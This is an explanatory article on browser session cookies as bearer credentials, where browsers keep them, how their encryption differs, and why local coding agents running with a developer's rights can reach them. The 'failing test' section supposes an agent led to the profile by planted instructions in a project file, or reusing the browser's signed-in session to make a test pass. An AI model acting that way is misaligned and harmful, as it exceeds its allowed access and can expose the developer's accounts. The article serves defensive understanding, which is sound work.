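# Browser cookies and saved sessions as credentials that local AI agents can read

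## Browser profiles, session cookies and coding agents

A web browser keeps its user signed in to websites by storing small pieces of data called cookies in a folder on the user's computer. Once a site has checked a password, it gives the browser a cookie, which it then accepts in place of the password. The folder is normally in the home directory, which holds the user's documents, settings and application data. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files and runs commands on a developer's machine, and it normally has the same access to the home directory as the developer. Most of its work doesn't require opening the browser's folder, but ordinary file permissions don't prevent it from doing so.

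### Cookies

HTTP, the protocol browsers and web servers use to exchange pages, is mostly stateless, so nothing in the protocol itself connects a request for an inbox with the sign-in form that the same person submitted a minute earlier. Cookies provide that connection, as *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011) describes. The server sends a name and a value in the Set-Cookie header of its response. The browser stores the pair and sends it back in a Cookie header with later requests to the same site. The IESG (2025), the steering group that approves internet standards, has since approved a successor to Barth's document, which defines the same two headers.

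Barth's first example is a session identifier, a cookie named SID whose value is sixteen random-looking characters. The browser can return this value without interpreting it. On the server, the value typically points to a record of who signed in and when. When a user signs in, the server checks the password, and perhaps a code from a phone, then sends the cookie. The browser returns the cookie with each later request so that the server can identify the account. Without the cookie or something like it, the user would have to enter the password again for every page.

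A server can limit the sites and paths to which the browser returns a cookie, restrict the cookie to encrypted connections, or hide it from scripts running in a web page. These settings control only the browser's behaviour, so they have no effect on another program that has a copy of the cookie's value.

The server can also set an expiry date, and the browser may then keep the cookie through restarts until that date. Without a date, the cookie lasts until the "current session" ends, and Barth lets the browser decide when that is. Web developers often use "session cookie" only for cookies without a date. Here the term covers any value that a website gives a browser after sign-in and later accepts as proof of who is asking, including values saved to disk, because what a cookie does matters more to an account's security than when it expires. Saved values let a person restart a laptop and still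 be signed in to webmail.

### Browser profiles

Browsers save cookies in a profile. Mozilla's *Profiles, Shmofiles* describes the profile as the folder where Firefox keeps everything it needs to run the way its user has set it up. Mozilla's list of the profile's contents includes one file for all the cookies, which usually record site preferences or whether the user is signed in, and two files for saved passwords. Other files hold browsing history, bookmarks and downloads, text typed into forms, open tabs, and permissions granted to particular sites. The profile also contains a folder for extensions, which are add-on programs that change how the browser works, and site data, a larger store that websites can use instead of cookies. The profile is separate from the browser program, so uninstalling Firefox doesn't remove it.

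Chrome stores each profile in its own subfolder of a single parent folder, according to *User Data Directory*, a page from Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome. Someone with a work profile and a personal one therefore has two sets of cookies in separate subfolders. Chrome keeps the two sets apart while it runs, but both subfolders belong to the same user account on the computer.

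The default locations differ in their details and agree on the home directory:

- On Windows, Chrome and Firefox both use AppData, a folder inside the home directory. Windows hides it by default, which changes what a person browsing the files sees and makes no difference to a program that has the path.
- On macOS, Chrome, Firefox and Safari all use the Library folder. Safari's cookie files lie partly in a container set aside for Safari, as CyberArk's *The Current State of Browser Cookies* describes.
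- On Linux, Chrome uses a hidden folder for application settings. Firefox long had a hidden folder of its own, but according to UbuntuHandbook's *Firefox 147.0 is Out with Custom Shortcuts & XDG Directories Support* (2026), new installations since January 2026 put the profile among the other applications' settings, while existing installations stay where they were. A rule that blocks only the old Firefox folder will miss the new one.

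These are defaults, and a user can start Chrome or Firefox with a profile stored somewhere else.

In *User Profiles*, Somé, Durumeric and colleagues (2025) describe their study as the first systematic security study of browser profile folders. They conclude that every modern browser except the privacy-focused Tor Browser keeps sensitive data in the home directory with little or no protection. Their own comparison is more mixed. Chrome and related browsers encrypt cookies and passwords, Firefox encrypts passwords but leaves cookies readable, and most of the attacks the researchers tried did not affect Safari. Browsing history is unencrypted in all three.

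### A program has the rights of its user

Programs other than the browser can normally open the browser's files because desktop operating systems mostly control access by user. Microsoft's *Access tokens* describes the Windows version. When someone logs on, Windows creates a token that records the account's identity and privileges, and every process that runs on the user's behalf has a copy. Windows uses the token to identify the user when a process tries to open something protected. macOS and Linux attach a user number to each process and compare it with the file's owner and permissions. These basic checks don't depend on which program is opening the file, so a text editor, a game, or a newly downloaded script can normally open whatever its user can open, including the browser profile.

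Android stores Chrome's data in a directory specific to the app, and iPhones store it in the app's own sandbox. Desktop systems developed without that kind of separation between programs. In *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, Alpert (2025) points out that separate user accounts would provide a boundary, but that in practice people do all their work under one account. She adds that users have no good way to give an agent access to the whole computer while excluding the password manager, the bank account and a few credential files.

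Chrome's developers treat the user's-rights rule as a fact they cannot change. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* excludes attacks by software running under the user's account from the threats Chrome tries to defeat. The developers argue that no application could guarantee a defence against such software, because it can read any data the account owns, replace programs and change configuration files. Somé and colleagues disagree and want browsers to treat the disk as untrusted. They point out that Chrome already goes further than its stated policy by encrypting cookies before saving them. The two positions are closer than they look, because the FAQ is about guaranteed protection, and a measure can make theft harder without guaranteeing protection.

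macOS is a partial exception to the rule. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* explains that an app needs the user's consent before it can open files in Desktop, Documents, Downloads, iCloud Drive or network volumes, and that a user must explicitly add any app that needs the full disk. This second permission, Full Disk Access, also guards Safari's data, Mail and Messages, according to Tenable's *2.6.2.1 Audit Full Disk Access for Applications*. Neither list names the part of the Library folder where Chrome and Firefox keep their profiles.

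The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) notes that these checks also apply to command-line tools. A command-line tool has no window in which to show a consent prompt, so macOS attributes its request to the parent app. For commands typed in Terminal, the Mac's command-line app, that parent is Terminal itself. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) gives this as the reason many people prefer to grant Terminal Full Disk Access. A coding agent started from Terminal would then normally have the same access, including to Safari's data, even if the user granted it years earlier for another purpose.

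### Coding agents and what surrounds them

Anthropic's *Overview* of Claude Code describes a coding agent that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands. *How Claude Code works*, also from Anthropic, gives the example of fixing an authentication bug, where the agent searches for the relevant files, reads several of them, edits them together and runs the tests. The language model usually runs on the vendor's servers. The program on the developer's machine opens the files and runs the commands that the model's output calls for, then sends the results back to the model. Whatever the agent reads this way therefore usually leaves the machine.

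Somé and colleagues rank local attackers by what they can do to a browser profile. The weakest can only read it, stronger ones can also write to it, and the strongest can also run commands on the machine. A coding agent with its usual tools and no restrictions can do all three, so it has the abilities of the strongest attacker in the ranking, although it is not an attacker and its user started it on purpose.

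A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on the files, network addresses and services that a process can reach. It removes some of the rights the process would otherwise get from its user. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox in which the user defines which files and network domains the agent's shell commands can access. The limits also apply to any process those commands start. Agents differ in how much a sandbox covers and whether it is on by default. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's sandbox does not cover the built-in tool for reading files.

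A key store is the operating-system service that holds or unlocks an application's encryption key. macOS has the Keychain, Linux desktops have a keyring or wallet, and Windows has the Data Protection API (DPAPI), which encrypts data so that programs running as the same user can decrypt it. A program that can read and copy an encrypted cookie file may therefore be unable to use the cookies until it also gets the key.

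An infostealer is malware that collects cookies, passwords and other secrets from a computer and sends them to its operator. Some infostealers arrive inside ordinary-looking software packages. Somé and colleagues cite several reports of open-source packages that took saved passwords, session cookies or whole browser profiles from the machines of people who installed them. They observe that these packages target the browser's files even though they could do nearly anything on the victim's machine. This is probably because a signed-in session is worth more to a thief than most of what else is on a laptop. An infostealer running under a developer's account starts with the same rights as a coding agent under that account. The two differ in who directs them and for what purpose, but the file permissions on a browser profile don't depend on either.

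### A failing test

Suppose a developer has three sites open in her browser: the code host where her company keeps its source code, the cloud console where she manages the company's servers and databases, and her webmail. She signed in to all of them days ago and has not typed a password since. She starts a coding agent from a terminal in her project folder and asks it to fix a failing test.

If all goes well, the agent reads the errors, changes the code and reruns the tests until they pass, as Anthropic's *Claude Code* describes. It needs the project folder, the programs that run the tests, and perhaps a package or two from the internet, but not the browser. However, the cookies for all three sites may well be on the same disk, a few folders away from the project, and the agent runs with her permissions.

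The sessions differ in how much harm someone could do by misusing them. Someone with the code host session could change software that her colleagues and customers will later run. The cloud console session might let them copy or delete a database, or run up a large bill. The webmail session could let them take over her accounts on other sites, because those sites send password-reset links there, even though it looks the least harmful of the three.

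Which of those sessions the agent could use depends on her browser and operating system, the limits she has set for the agent, and whether each site would accept its cookie from anything other than her browser. Something would also have to lead the agent from the test to the profile. A project file might contain instructions that an outsider planted for the agent, or a package the agent installs might be an infostealer. It could also happen without an outsider. If the test fails because it needs a signed-in account, the agent might look for a way to make it pass and find that the browser already has one.

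## Why a session cookie works without the password or second factor

A website normally checks a user's password and second factor once, at sign-in, and for most later requests it checks only the session cookie. Someone who copies the cookie can therefore use the account without signing in. How much they can do depends on how long the site keeps the session open and which actions require a new password or second-factor check.

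### One sign-in, step by step

Suppose the developer with the failing test keeps her code on GitHub. She signs in like this:

1. She enters her username and password, and GitHub checks them.
2. GitHub asks for a second factor, which is further evidence that she is the account's owner, such as a code from an app on her phone. She could use a passkey instead, a cryptographic key that her device or password manager holds for her. GitHub accepts a passkey in place of both the password and the code.
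3. The server creates a record of the session, with a long random key that points to it.
4. The server sends the key to her browser in a cookie.
5. The browser returns the cookie with each later request. The server looks up the key and, if it finds a live session, treats the request as hers.

GitHub checks the second factor in step 2. Every later page view repeats only step 5, which involves neither the password nor the phone.

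GitHub's *Modeling your App's User Session*, an undated post about an early version of its system, describes the last three steps in more detail. The key was 32 random bytes, far too long to guess. The server looked up the session using only the key, and accepted it if the session had been used in the past two weeks and not revoked. It also saved the network address and browser type, but only to help users recognise their own sessions in a list. GitHub may well check more today.

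NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US standards institute's guidelines on digital identity, gives a security reason for not making users log in again with every request. People who constantly have to present credentials look for workarounds, such as having software remember them, and the site then has less evidence that the user is present.

According to an archived 2021 page from GitHub, it asks for the second-factor code again after the user signs out, on a new device, or when the session expires. A thief's laptop is a new device in the ordinary sense, but a thief with a working cookie doesn't need to sign in, so GitHub never runs its sign-in checks. GitHub also gives a browser with deleted cookies as an example of an unrecognised device, so it probably recognises devices at least partly by their cookies.

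NIST recommends that a session inherit the assurance level of the sign-in that started it, so a session that began with two factors still counts as a two-factor session. Yet NIST's *B.6 Session Management*, a companion to the previous edition of the guidelines, acknowledges that the session secret is only a single factor. The current edition recommends that session secrets not survive a restart of the browser or computer if anyone who holds them can use them. The guidelines are written for US government services, and many commercial sites save sessions for convenience instead.

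### What makes it a bearer credential

A bearer credential works for whoever presents it. OAuth is a system that lets a user give an app access to an account without giving it the password. A specification for it, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as anyone else who has it. The holder doesn't have to prove possession of a cryptographic key.

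An ordinary session cookie fits both parts of the definition. The server receives the same string of characters whether the browser or another program sends it. Copying the cookie leaves the original in place, so the user stays signed in and sees no obvious sign that it was copied.

A site can add checks so that having the cookie is not always enough to use the session. It can check whether the network address has changed, or use Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a protocol that renews short-lived cookies only if the browser proves it holds a private key kept on the device.

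### Compared with other credentials

A developer's computer often holds several kinds of credential for the same account. An API key is a string that a program sends to a service instead of signing in. GitHub calls its version a personal access token. An OAuth refresh token is a longer-lived value that an app exchanges for new short-lived access tokens. The table gives GitHub's lifetimes for both.

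| Credential | Who can use it | How broad its powers are | How long it lasts | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | Anyone with a copy, unless the site adds a check | Most of what the user can do while signed in | Hours to months, depending on the site | End the session on the server |
| Password | Anyone who knows it, if the account has no second factor | Full sign-in, and often the new check before sensitive actions | Until the user changes it | Change it |
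| API key (GitHub personal access token) | Anyone with a copy | The permissions the user gave it | Up to a year or without expiry for the newer type; long-lived for the older one | Delete it; GitHub also revokes it after a year without use |
| OAuth refresh token (GitHub App) | Anyone with a copy, though a service may also require the app's own secret | What the user allowed the app to do | Six months | Withdraw the app's authorisation |
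| Passkey | Someone who can unlock the device or password manager that holds it | Full sign-in in one step, and often the new check before sensitive actions | Until the user removes it | Remove it from the account |

A stolen session cookie may be enough to open an account protected by two-factor authentication, even though a stolen password alone is not. But the password doesn't expire with the session, and on many sites it also lets a thief confirm sensitive changes.

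Passkeys are much harder to steal in use. The site sends a random challenge, the device signs it with a private key, and the site checks the signature, so nothing sent over the network can be reused to sign in again. But a passkey protects only the sign-in. Unless the site adds further protection, the browser then receives the same kind of cookie as it would after a password and a code.

Ending a browser session doesn't necessarily revoke access tokens and refresh tokens, which NIST warns can remain valid long after the session in which the user approved them. A developer who suspects that someone has copied her home directory therefore has to revoke them separately.

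### What HttpOnly, Secure and SameSite do

Three of the settings, or attributes, that a server can attach to a cookie are meant for security, and each deals with a different kind of attack. Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions*, describe them as follows:

- Secure restricts the cookie to encrypted connections, so that someone watching the network can't read it.
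- HttpOnly hides the cookie from JavaScript in web pages. If an attacker manages to plant a script on a site, the script can't simply read the session cookie and send it away.
- SameSite limits when the browser attaches the cookie to requests that come from another site. This makes it harder for a malicious page to make the browser perform an action on a site where the user is signed in.

NIST requires the first for session cookies and recommends the other two. They are worth having, but only the browser enforces them, so they don't restrict another program that has copied the cookie from the disk. The browser normally sends back only the cookie's name and value, so the server can't tell from the cookie itself which program sent it.

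The browser discards a cookie after its expiry date, but a copy elsewhere remains. NIST therefore forbids sites from relying on that date to enforce session limits, so the server must decide when a session ends.

Some browser extensions can get around the attributes too. Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes point out that those with the right permissions can read HttpOnly cookies and see Secure cookies before the browser encrypts the request.

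### Evidence that a copy is enough

Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes tested this by using their own extension to collect cookies from several sites, including Google, Amazon and Facebook. They added the cookies to a new installation of Firefox, which opened their test accounts without asking for credentials. Each account required a combination of cookies, which is easy to get for someone who can copy all of them. The researchers tested a few accounts and don't report moving the cookies to a different network.

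*Shepherd* (Jonker, Kalkman and colleagues, 2018) describes a far larger study, which used a program that signs in to websites automatically. The researchers took usernames and passwords for 50,439 sites from BugMeNot, a public collection of shared logins for people who don't want to register. Many of the logins didn't work, but the program reached a verified signed-in page on 6,273 sites. The researchers classed 2,579 of those, about 41%, as susceptible to session hijacking, in which an attacker takes over someone else's signed-in session.

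That 41% is the share of sites that didn't use the Secure attribute, the SameSite attribute, or an instruction to browsers to use only encrypted connections. It measures how many sites left their cookies exposed to theft over the network. A thief who copies cookies from a disk doesn't need any of those protections to be missing, so the other 59% of sites are not necessarily safe from this kind of theft.

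In a much smaller but more relevant test, the researchers tried to take over sessions by hand on "a handful" of sites, and the authentication cookie was enough every time. The automated part of the study provides some indirect support. To verify a sign-in, the program visited each site with its cookies and again without them, and counted the sign-in only if the site appeared signed in the first time and signed out the second. The signed-in state therefore depended on cookies on all 6,273 sites. This doesn't rule out other checks, since a site that also compared network addresses would have passed the same test.

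The sample is also skewed. BugMeNot excludes banks and removes any site whose owner asks, and sites whose logins people share may have little worth protecting. When Jonker and colleagues signed in through Facebook instead, only 18 of 383 verified sites (4.7%) were susceptible by the same measure. They advise against extrapolating from the BugMeNot result.

The same thing happened outside a laboratory in a 2023 attack on Okta, which provides sign-in for other companies' employees. Okta's support staff ask customers with a technical problem to upload a HAR file, a recording of browser traffic, so that they can reproduce the problem. Okta (2023) explained after the attack that these files can contain cookies and session tokens that let someone else impersonate the user.

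In Okta's account of the breach, *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, Bradbury (2023) reports that an intruder had access to support files from 134 customers between 28 September and 17 October. Some were HAR files containing session tokens, which the intruder used to take over the sessions of five customers. The targets included 1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare, which all sell security products. Bradbury doesn't say how many files held live tokens or how many tokens the intruder tried, so the success rate can't be calculated from these figures.

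These tokens came from support files rather than a browser profile, but like a cookie copied from a disk, they worked for someone other than the person who had signed in. According to Krebs on Security (2023), the intruders could use them to change customer accounts, for example by adding authorised users. Such changes can remain in place after the session ends.

It also took time to find the source. 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, and Okta at first suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. Okta didn't disable the support-system account the intruder was using until 17 October. The account's password had been saved in Chrome, to a personal Google profile that an Okta employee had signed in to on a work laptop. Bradbury thinks the intruder most likely got the password by compromising the employee's Google account or personal device.

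It is harder to establish how often infostealers take session cookies. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026), an announcement from Google, calls session theft a prevalent threat. It describes malware that takes existing cookies or waits for the user to sign in to new accounts, and criminals who bundle and sell the access. It also reports a "significant reduction" in theft for sessions protected by Device Bound Session Credentials. But it doesn't give the number of stolen sessions or the size of the reduction, and Google is introducing its own remedy. The post is good evidence that the trade exists and that Google takes it seriously, but a developer can't use it to estimate her own risk.

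### How far a copied cookie goes

Having a session cookie is roughly equivalent to being signed in, which usually gives less than full control of the account and doesn't last forever.

Sites can limit how long a session lasts in total, how long it can go unused, or both. GitHub typically marks a session for deletion after two weeks of inactivity. An inactivity limit gives little protection while the real user is still active, because her browser and the thief's copy of the cookie refer to the same session, so each visit she makes can keep the stolen copy working.

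Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has several layers of sessions. Employees of a company that uses AWS's IAM Identity Center first sign in to a portal, which starts a session that lasts eight hours by default, according to AWS's *User interactive sessions*. Administrators can extend it to 90 days, according to AWS's *Understanding authentication sessions in IAM Identity Center*. Opening a particular AWS account from the portal starts another session, which lasts one hour by default and twelve at most. Someone who signs in to the AWS console without going through the portal gets a twelve-hour session, according to an answer on the AWS re:Post forum, *AWS console session expiration*.

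For comparison, Jones and Hardt recommend that bearer tokens last an hour or less, particularly in web browsers, where they may leak.

Signing out removes the cookie from the user's browser, but whether it also disables copies of the cookie depends on the server. If the server keeps a record of each session, it can mark the session as ended and refuse every copy. GitHub gave this as a reason for keeping session records, since a site cannot revoke a signed cookie that simply contains a user's ID. Changing the password disables copies only if the site also ends existing sessions.

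Even with records, revocation can be slow. If an employee signs out of the AWS portal, or an administrator ends her session, she can't open anything new from it. Applications that are already open stop within about 30 minutes. Existing sessions in AWS accounts continue until their own limit, up to twelve hours later, to avoid interrupting long-running work. A company that discovers a theft in the morning may therefore still have the thief in its account that evening, unless administrators block the access another way.

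After the 2023 attack, Okta began to make administrators authenticate again when it detects a change of network. This would stop many thieves who use a stolen cookie from another network. Jonker and colleagues say that tying a cookie to a network address defeats simple copying, although they call the measure "far from perfect". It does little against a program on the user's own computer, such as a coding agent, because the program's requests normally come from the same address as the browser's.

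According to GitHub's *Sudo mode*, a signed-in user has to authenticate again before deleting the account, changing an email address, adding an SSH key (a key for connecting to GitHub from the command line), creating a personal access token or viewing recovery codes. These are the actions a thief would most want to take, because several of them turn a temporary session into lasting access.

After a successful check, the session stays in sudo mode until two hours pass without a sensitive action. The mode belongs to the session, so a copy of the cookie would probably share it during that time. Most employees whose companies manage their GitHub accounts through an outside identity provider don't get the prompt, because GitHub holds no credentials for them. GitHub is previewing an option that sends them back to the identity provider for the check.

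GitHub's list of protected actions, which GitHub describes as incomplete, doesn't include reading private code or editing a file in the browser. Someone with the developer's cookie could probably do both without her password or phone.

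## Reading the cookie file and obtaining usable cookies

A program that copies a browser's cookie file doesn't always get cookies it can use. Firefox saves the values as plain text, so opening the file is enough. Chrome encrypts them and keeps the key elsewhere, and macOS stops most programs from opening Safari's files. "Access to the profile" can therefore mean being able to read files, change them, or run other programs, including ones that can request a key from the operating system.

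### Reading, changing and running

The three local attackers in Somé and Durumeric's ranking differ in these abilities. None of them has administrator rights:

- The read attacker can open files in the profile and send copies elsewhere, but can't change anything. This could be another user of a shared Linux machine whose home directories are open to everyone, or someone who persuades the victim to hand over the profile folder.
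- The write attacker can also change files in the profile, but can't run commands. A bug in an ordinary program, such as a local print server that saves files where it shouldn't, can give an outsider this ability.
- The execute attacker can also run commands on the machine. Malicious software packages normally have at least this ability.

Encryption works well against the read attacker, who gets a file of unreadable values, but less well against the execute attacker. A browser has to decrypt its own cookies whenever it starts, usually without asking the user for anything, so something on the machine must unlock the key for it. A program that can run commands can try to get the key the same way.

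An attacker who can modify the browser profile may not need the decryption key, because the browser decrypts its own data and can be made to misuse it. This attack depends on the browser not detecting the change.

The researchers examined three families of browsers: Firefox and related browsers, Chrome and others based on Chromium (such as Edge, Opera, Brave and Vivaldi), and Safari and the smaller Orion. Together these made up about 97% of desktop browser use in March 2025. For each family, they recorded which data the browser encrypts and which it protects with an integrity check that detects changes made by another program.

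| Data in the profile | Firefox | Chromium browsers | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies | No protection | Encryption | No finding given |
| Saved passwords | Encryption | Encryption | Encryption and integrity check |
| Extensions | Integrity check | Integrity check | No finding given |
| Camera, microphone and other device permissions | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| History, bookmarks and downloads | No protection | No protection | No protection |
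| Preferences | No protection | Integrity check | No finding given |
| Added root certificates | No protection | No protection | No finding given |

A program that can write to the browser profile can do a lot of damage without touching the cookies. It could add a false root certificate. The browser uses root certificates to help decide which websites are genuine, so a false one can let an attacker read private traffic. The program could also give a malicious site permission to use the camera, and the browser wouldn't ask the user.

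The study's main result for session cookies is that the read attacker can take over sessions in Firefox but not in Chromium browsers. The write and execute attackers can do it in both. The researchers report no session takeover in Safari by any of the three attackers, but they also don't report how Safari protects cookies, so this isn't evidence that an attack on Safari's cookies would fail.

The write attacker succeeded against Chromium without finding or breaking the encryption key. Chromium's encryption hid the cookie values but didn't let the browser check that a value still belonged to the site that had set it. The researchers recommend storing the site's identity inside the encrypted data and checking it after decryption. Their result applies to the versions they tested. Chromium may have fixed this weakness since, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

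The read attacker's failure against Chromium also depends on the attacker being unable to obtain the key. Where Chrome keeps the key and which programs can request it vary by operating system.

### Firefox has no cookie key to obtain

Solita's *I tried stealing my own browser cookies* (2025) describes a small independent test whose results match the study's. The tester used sessions on GitHub and on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The tester could read Firefox's cookies on every operating system tried, both on the original computer and on another machine with copies of the files. The sessions also worked from the other machine, and the results were the same for both services.

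Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes didn't report moving their copied cookies to another computer, as this test did. GitHub and Azure apparently required nothing that the second machine lacked. But this was only one test of two services, and a company could set stricter rules for its own accounts.

On Windows, the same tester couldn't read cookies from Chrome or Edge, even from copied files. Solita attributes this to DPAPI, the Windows key store. DPAPI explains why the copied files were useless on another machine, but it doesn't fully explain the failure on the original one, because it decrypts data for any program running as the same user. A more likely explanation is App-Bound Encryption, which Chrome also had by April 2025 and which restricts decryption to the application that encrypted the data. A failed attempt is also weaker evidence than a successful one, since a more skilled or persistent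 attacker might have got further.

Firefox does encrypt saved passwords. According to Somé and Durumeric, the key is stored in the same profile, encrypted with the Primary Password, which is empty unless the user sets one. The researchers list password theft from Firefox as requiring write access, but without a Primary Password, a program that can read the whole profile probably has everything it needs to decrypt the passwords.

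Firefox's Primary Password protects saved passwords but not cookies. In Mozilla's *Make Primary Password encrypt cookie db too*, a user asked for it to cover both, arguing that unencrypted cookies can be as dangerous as unencrypted passwords because a huge number of websites check only the cookie. Chromium had already been encrypting cookies for a long time.

Mozilla closed this request and marked a similar, older one WONTFIX, its label for changes it doesn't intend to make. In the discussion of the older request, a user objected that encrypting only the passwords creates a false sense of security. The objection seems fair, since someone who sets a Primary Password could reasonably expect it to protect accounts that are already signed in.

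Mozilla has since changed its position. In late 2025 one of its developers opened a plan, Mozilla's *[meta] Encrypt sensitive storage*, which says that Firefox profiles are "stored plainly on disk" and that Chrome already encrypts this kind of data. The plan has two parts: encrypting the databases and encrypting everything else. Cookies are in a database, and Firefox already had a component that could encrypt databases, so the database part looked fairly simple.

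By June 2026, Firefox included code to encrypt its databases, behind a setting. Mozilla's source code shows that when the setting is off, every database stays in plaintext. One of Mozilla's automated tests from the same period describes disabled encryption as the "landing default", meaning the feature's initial state. Digitec's *Firefox 161*, a report on a later release, covers a VPN option and a button for deleting browsing data but mentions no change to storage. This is only weak evidence that storage stayed the same, because a news report can leave things out. Most Firefox users probably still have readable cookies, but anyone who depends on this would need to check the version they run.

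Turning the setting on would not solve the whole problem either. With encryption enabled, Firefox gives each database its own key and protects those keys with one shared key. According to the developer's notes in Mozilla's *Automatically encrypt SQLite databases on disk*, the shared key was itself stored in an unencrypted file that any program with the same user's file access could read, "defeating the encryption layer's confidentiality story".

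A thief with only the cookie file would get nothing useful, but a program that could read the whole profile would still have the key. This protection would help if someone accidentally leaked a single file, but would do little against software that can search the home directory.

The same notes describe a stronger arrangement for Firefox Enterprise, Mozilla's edition for organisations. When the browser starts, a company server sends it a secret that it needs to unlock the shared key, so a copy of the profile alone is not enough to unlock the key. According to Mozilla's *SQLite encryption should use profileEncryption KEK instead of sqlite KEK*, the enterprise edition was already using such a secret for its databases in September 2026.

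Mozilla's *Firefox Enterprise 158.0, See All New Features, Updates and Fixes* gives 13 October 2026 as the first release date. The Enterprise edition requires the organisation to run its own administration server, so a developer who downloads Firefox for herself won't have it. Mozilla's developers have talked about using the operating system's key stores in the ordinary edition, which would bring Firefox closer to Chrome.

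### Safari depends on a macOS permission

On a Mac, a program needs Full Disk Access to open Safari's protected data. Without that permission, it may still be able to copy Chrome's cookie file, but it then has to find a way to decrypt the cookies.

The Eclectic Light Company reported in 2025 that programs started from a terminal normally share the terminal's permission. By the same rule, an agent started from a code editor's terminal panel should share the editor's permission. Apple could change the details in a later version. A developer can see which apps have the permission under Privacy & Security in the Mac's settings.

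Somé and Durumeric's findings on Safari are less useful here than their findings on the other browsers. They could read its history, bookmarks and list of downloads, and change which sites had permission to use the camera or microphone. They also found encrypted password data that they couldn't decode.

They could read Safari's history, which suggests that the program they used had Full Disk Access or an equivalent permission, although they don't discuss this. If so, their results describe what happens after the user has granted that permission. It isn't clear why they give no finding for cookies. One possible reason is that they looked in Safari's main folder, while CyberArk reports that some of the cookie files are in a separate container.

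The study therefore doesn't settle whether Safari has a second layer of protection for cookies. The cautious assumption is that a program can read them if it has Full Disk Access, but not otherwise.

### Session material outside the cookie file

Protecting the cookie file isn't enough if an agent can resume the same session with data stored elsewhere, such as in site storage, the files a browser uses to restore its tabs, or the sign-in state that testing tools save.

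Some web applications keep an access token in site storage instead of a cookie and use a script to attach it to their requests. This token is usually a bearer credential too. It may expire sooner than a session cookie, but some applications store a longer-lived refresh token with it.

text/plain's *Local Data Encryption in Chromium* (2020) lists passwords, cookies and credit card numbers among the data Chromium encrypts, and gives the browser cache as an example of data it doesn't. The cache holds copies of pages and images, which can be private even when they contain no credentials. Chromium also normally leaves local storage, the simplest kind of site storage, unencrypted. A site that moves its token from a cookie to local storage may therefore lose the protection that Chrome gives cookies on disk.

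In Firefox, site storage has the same weakness as the cookies, and the new database encryption would cover much of it if Mozilla turned it on. Mozilla has gone further for private windows. Mozilla's *Use a CipherStrategy for IndexedDB SQLite databases in private browsing mode* records that the code for encrypting IndexedDB, another kind of site storage, in those windows was ready for version 84, although Firefox didn't make IndexedDB available there until version 115. WebKit's *add support for encrypted localstorage* (2019), a request that is still open, proposes optional encryption of local storage in WebKit, the engine that Safari uses. The request doesn't show whether Apple encrypts local storage in its own builds of Safari, but the macOS permission protects Safari's files in any case.

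Session-restore files let a browser reopen its tabs after a crash or restart. To keep the user signed in, the browser may also have to save cookies that have no expiry date and would otherwise disappear when it closed. Firefox can keep these in its session-restore file, so a program could find a live session there even if the cookie database held nothing for that site.

Session-restore files are also harder for Mozilla to protect. They are not databases, and Mozilla's developers hadn't yet settled how to encrypt other file types. A version of Firefox with an encrypted cookie database could still leave some cookies readable in the restore file.

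Browser-testing tools are the easiest of the three to overlook, because they often save their data outside the profile. Playwright, a tool that drives a browser automatically, can sign in once and save the cookies and local storage to an ordinary text file. Later tests load the file and start already signed in, which saves time and avoids handling a second factor in every test.

If the developer's failing test uses such a file, the file may well be in the project folder, where the agent is likely to look, and no key store protects it. A leak might not matter much if the tests use a throwaway account on a test server. But if she signed in with her own account to get the tests working, the file holds a usable copy of her session. Neither blocking access to the browser profile nor even the best cookie encryption would protect the file, because the testing tool has already copied the values out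 of the browser.

### Whose job is it to protect the profile?

Browser makers disagree about how much of this they are responsible for. Chromium's security FAQ excludes local attackers from Chrome's threat model, the set of attacks that Chrome's developers promise to defend against.

Their best argument is that the browser needs the secret in usable form. In its answer about saved passwords, the FAQ points out that a password is available to web page scripts, in the browser's developer tools and in the memory of the running process, and that someone who controls the user's login can always get it from one of these. Much the same applies to cookies, except that some are hidden from scripts.

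Other Chromium browsers have taken similar positions. *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*, from Microsoft's Edge team, gives local attacks as its first example of reports that don't qualify for a reward, and says the reasoning applies to all modern browsers. Chromium's *security faq* says that adding a malicious extension is a security bug only if the attacker can do it without direct access to the profile. Opera told Somé and Durumeric that their report was a low priority because the attacker already had access to the files.

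The FAQ suggests full-disk encryption, a screen lock, a separate account for each person, and storing less data in Chrome. The first three help against thieves and other people who use the computer. They do little against a program that the user starts herself, because all her programs can read the encrypted disk once she has logged in. Storing less data does help, because it leaves fewer cookies for such a program to copy.

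Vivaldi told the researchers that defending against an attacker with file access is the operating system's job. There is a good case for this, because only the operating system can identify which program is opening the cookie file and block it. The browser can't block the other program, and may not even be running at the time. Safari on macOS shows that operating system protection can work for a browser. But a browser maker can't add the same protection to Windows, macOS and Linux by itself, so for now users have only the protection their system provides.

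Somé and Durumeric think browsers should do more, and their strongest argument is that not every attacker has total control. The FAQ's reasoning fits an attacker who can execute code, but a bug in a print server may let someone write files but not run code, and someone else may have only a copy of the profile. Encryption and integrity checks can stop these weaker attackers. A coding agent could be similarly limited if its sandbox lets it read the home directory but not the key store.

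They also argue that browsers have weakened the distinction between websites and local programs. The File System Access API in Chromium browsers lets a website read and change files in a folder that the user selects. Chrome keeps a list of sensitive folders that websites can't open this way. The researchers found that the list omitted the usual Firefox profile folder on Linux and the folders used by Snap and Flatpak, two Linux systems for installing applications. A site could therefore use one browser to access another's profile if the user gave permission.

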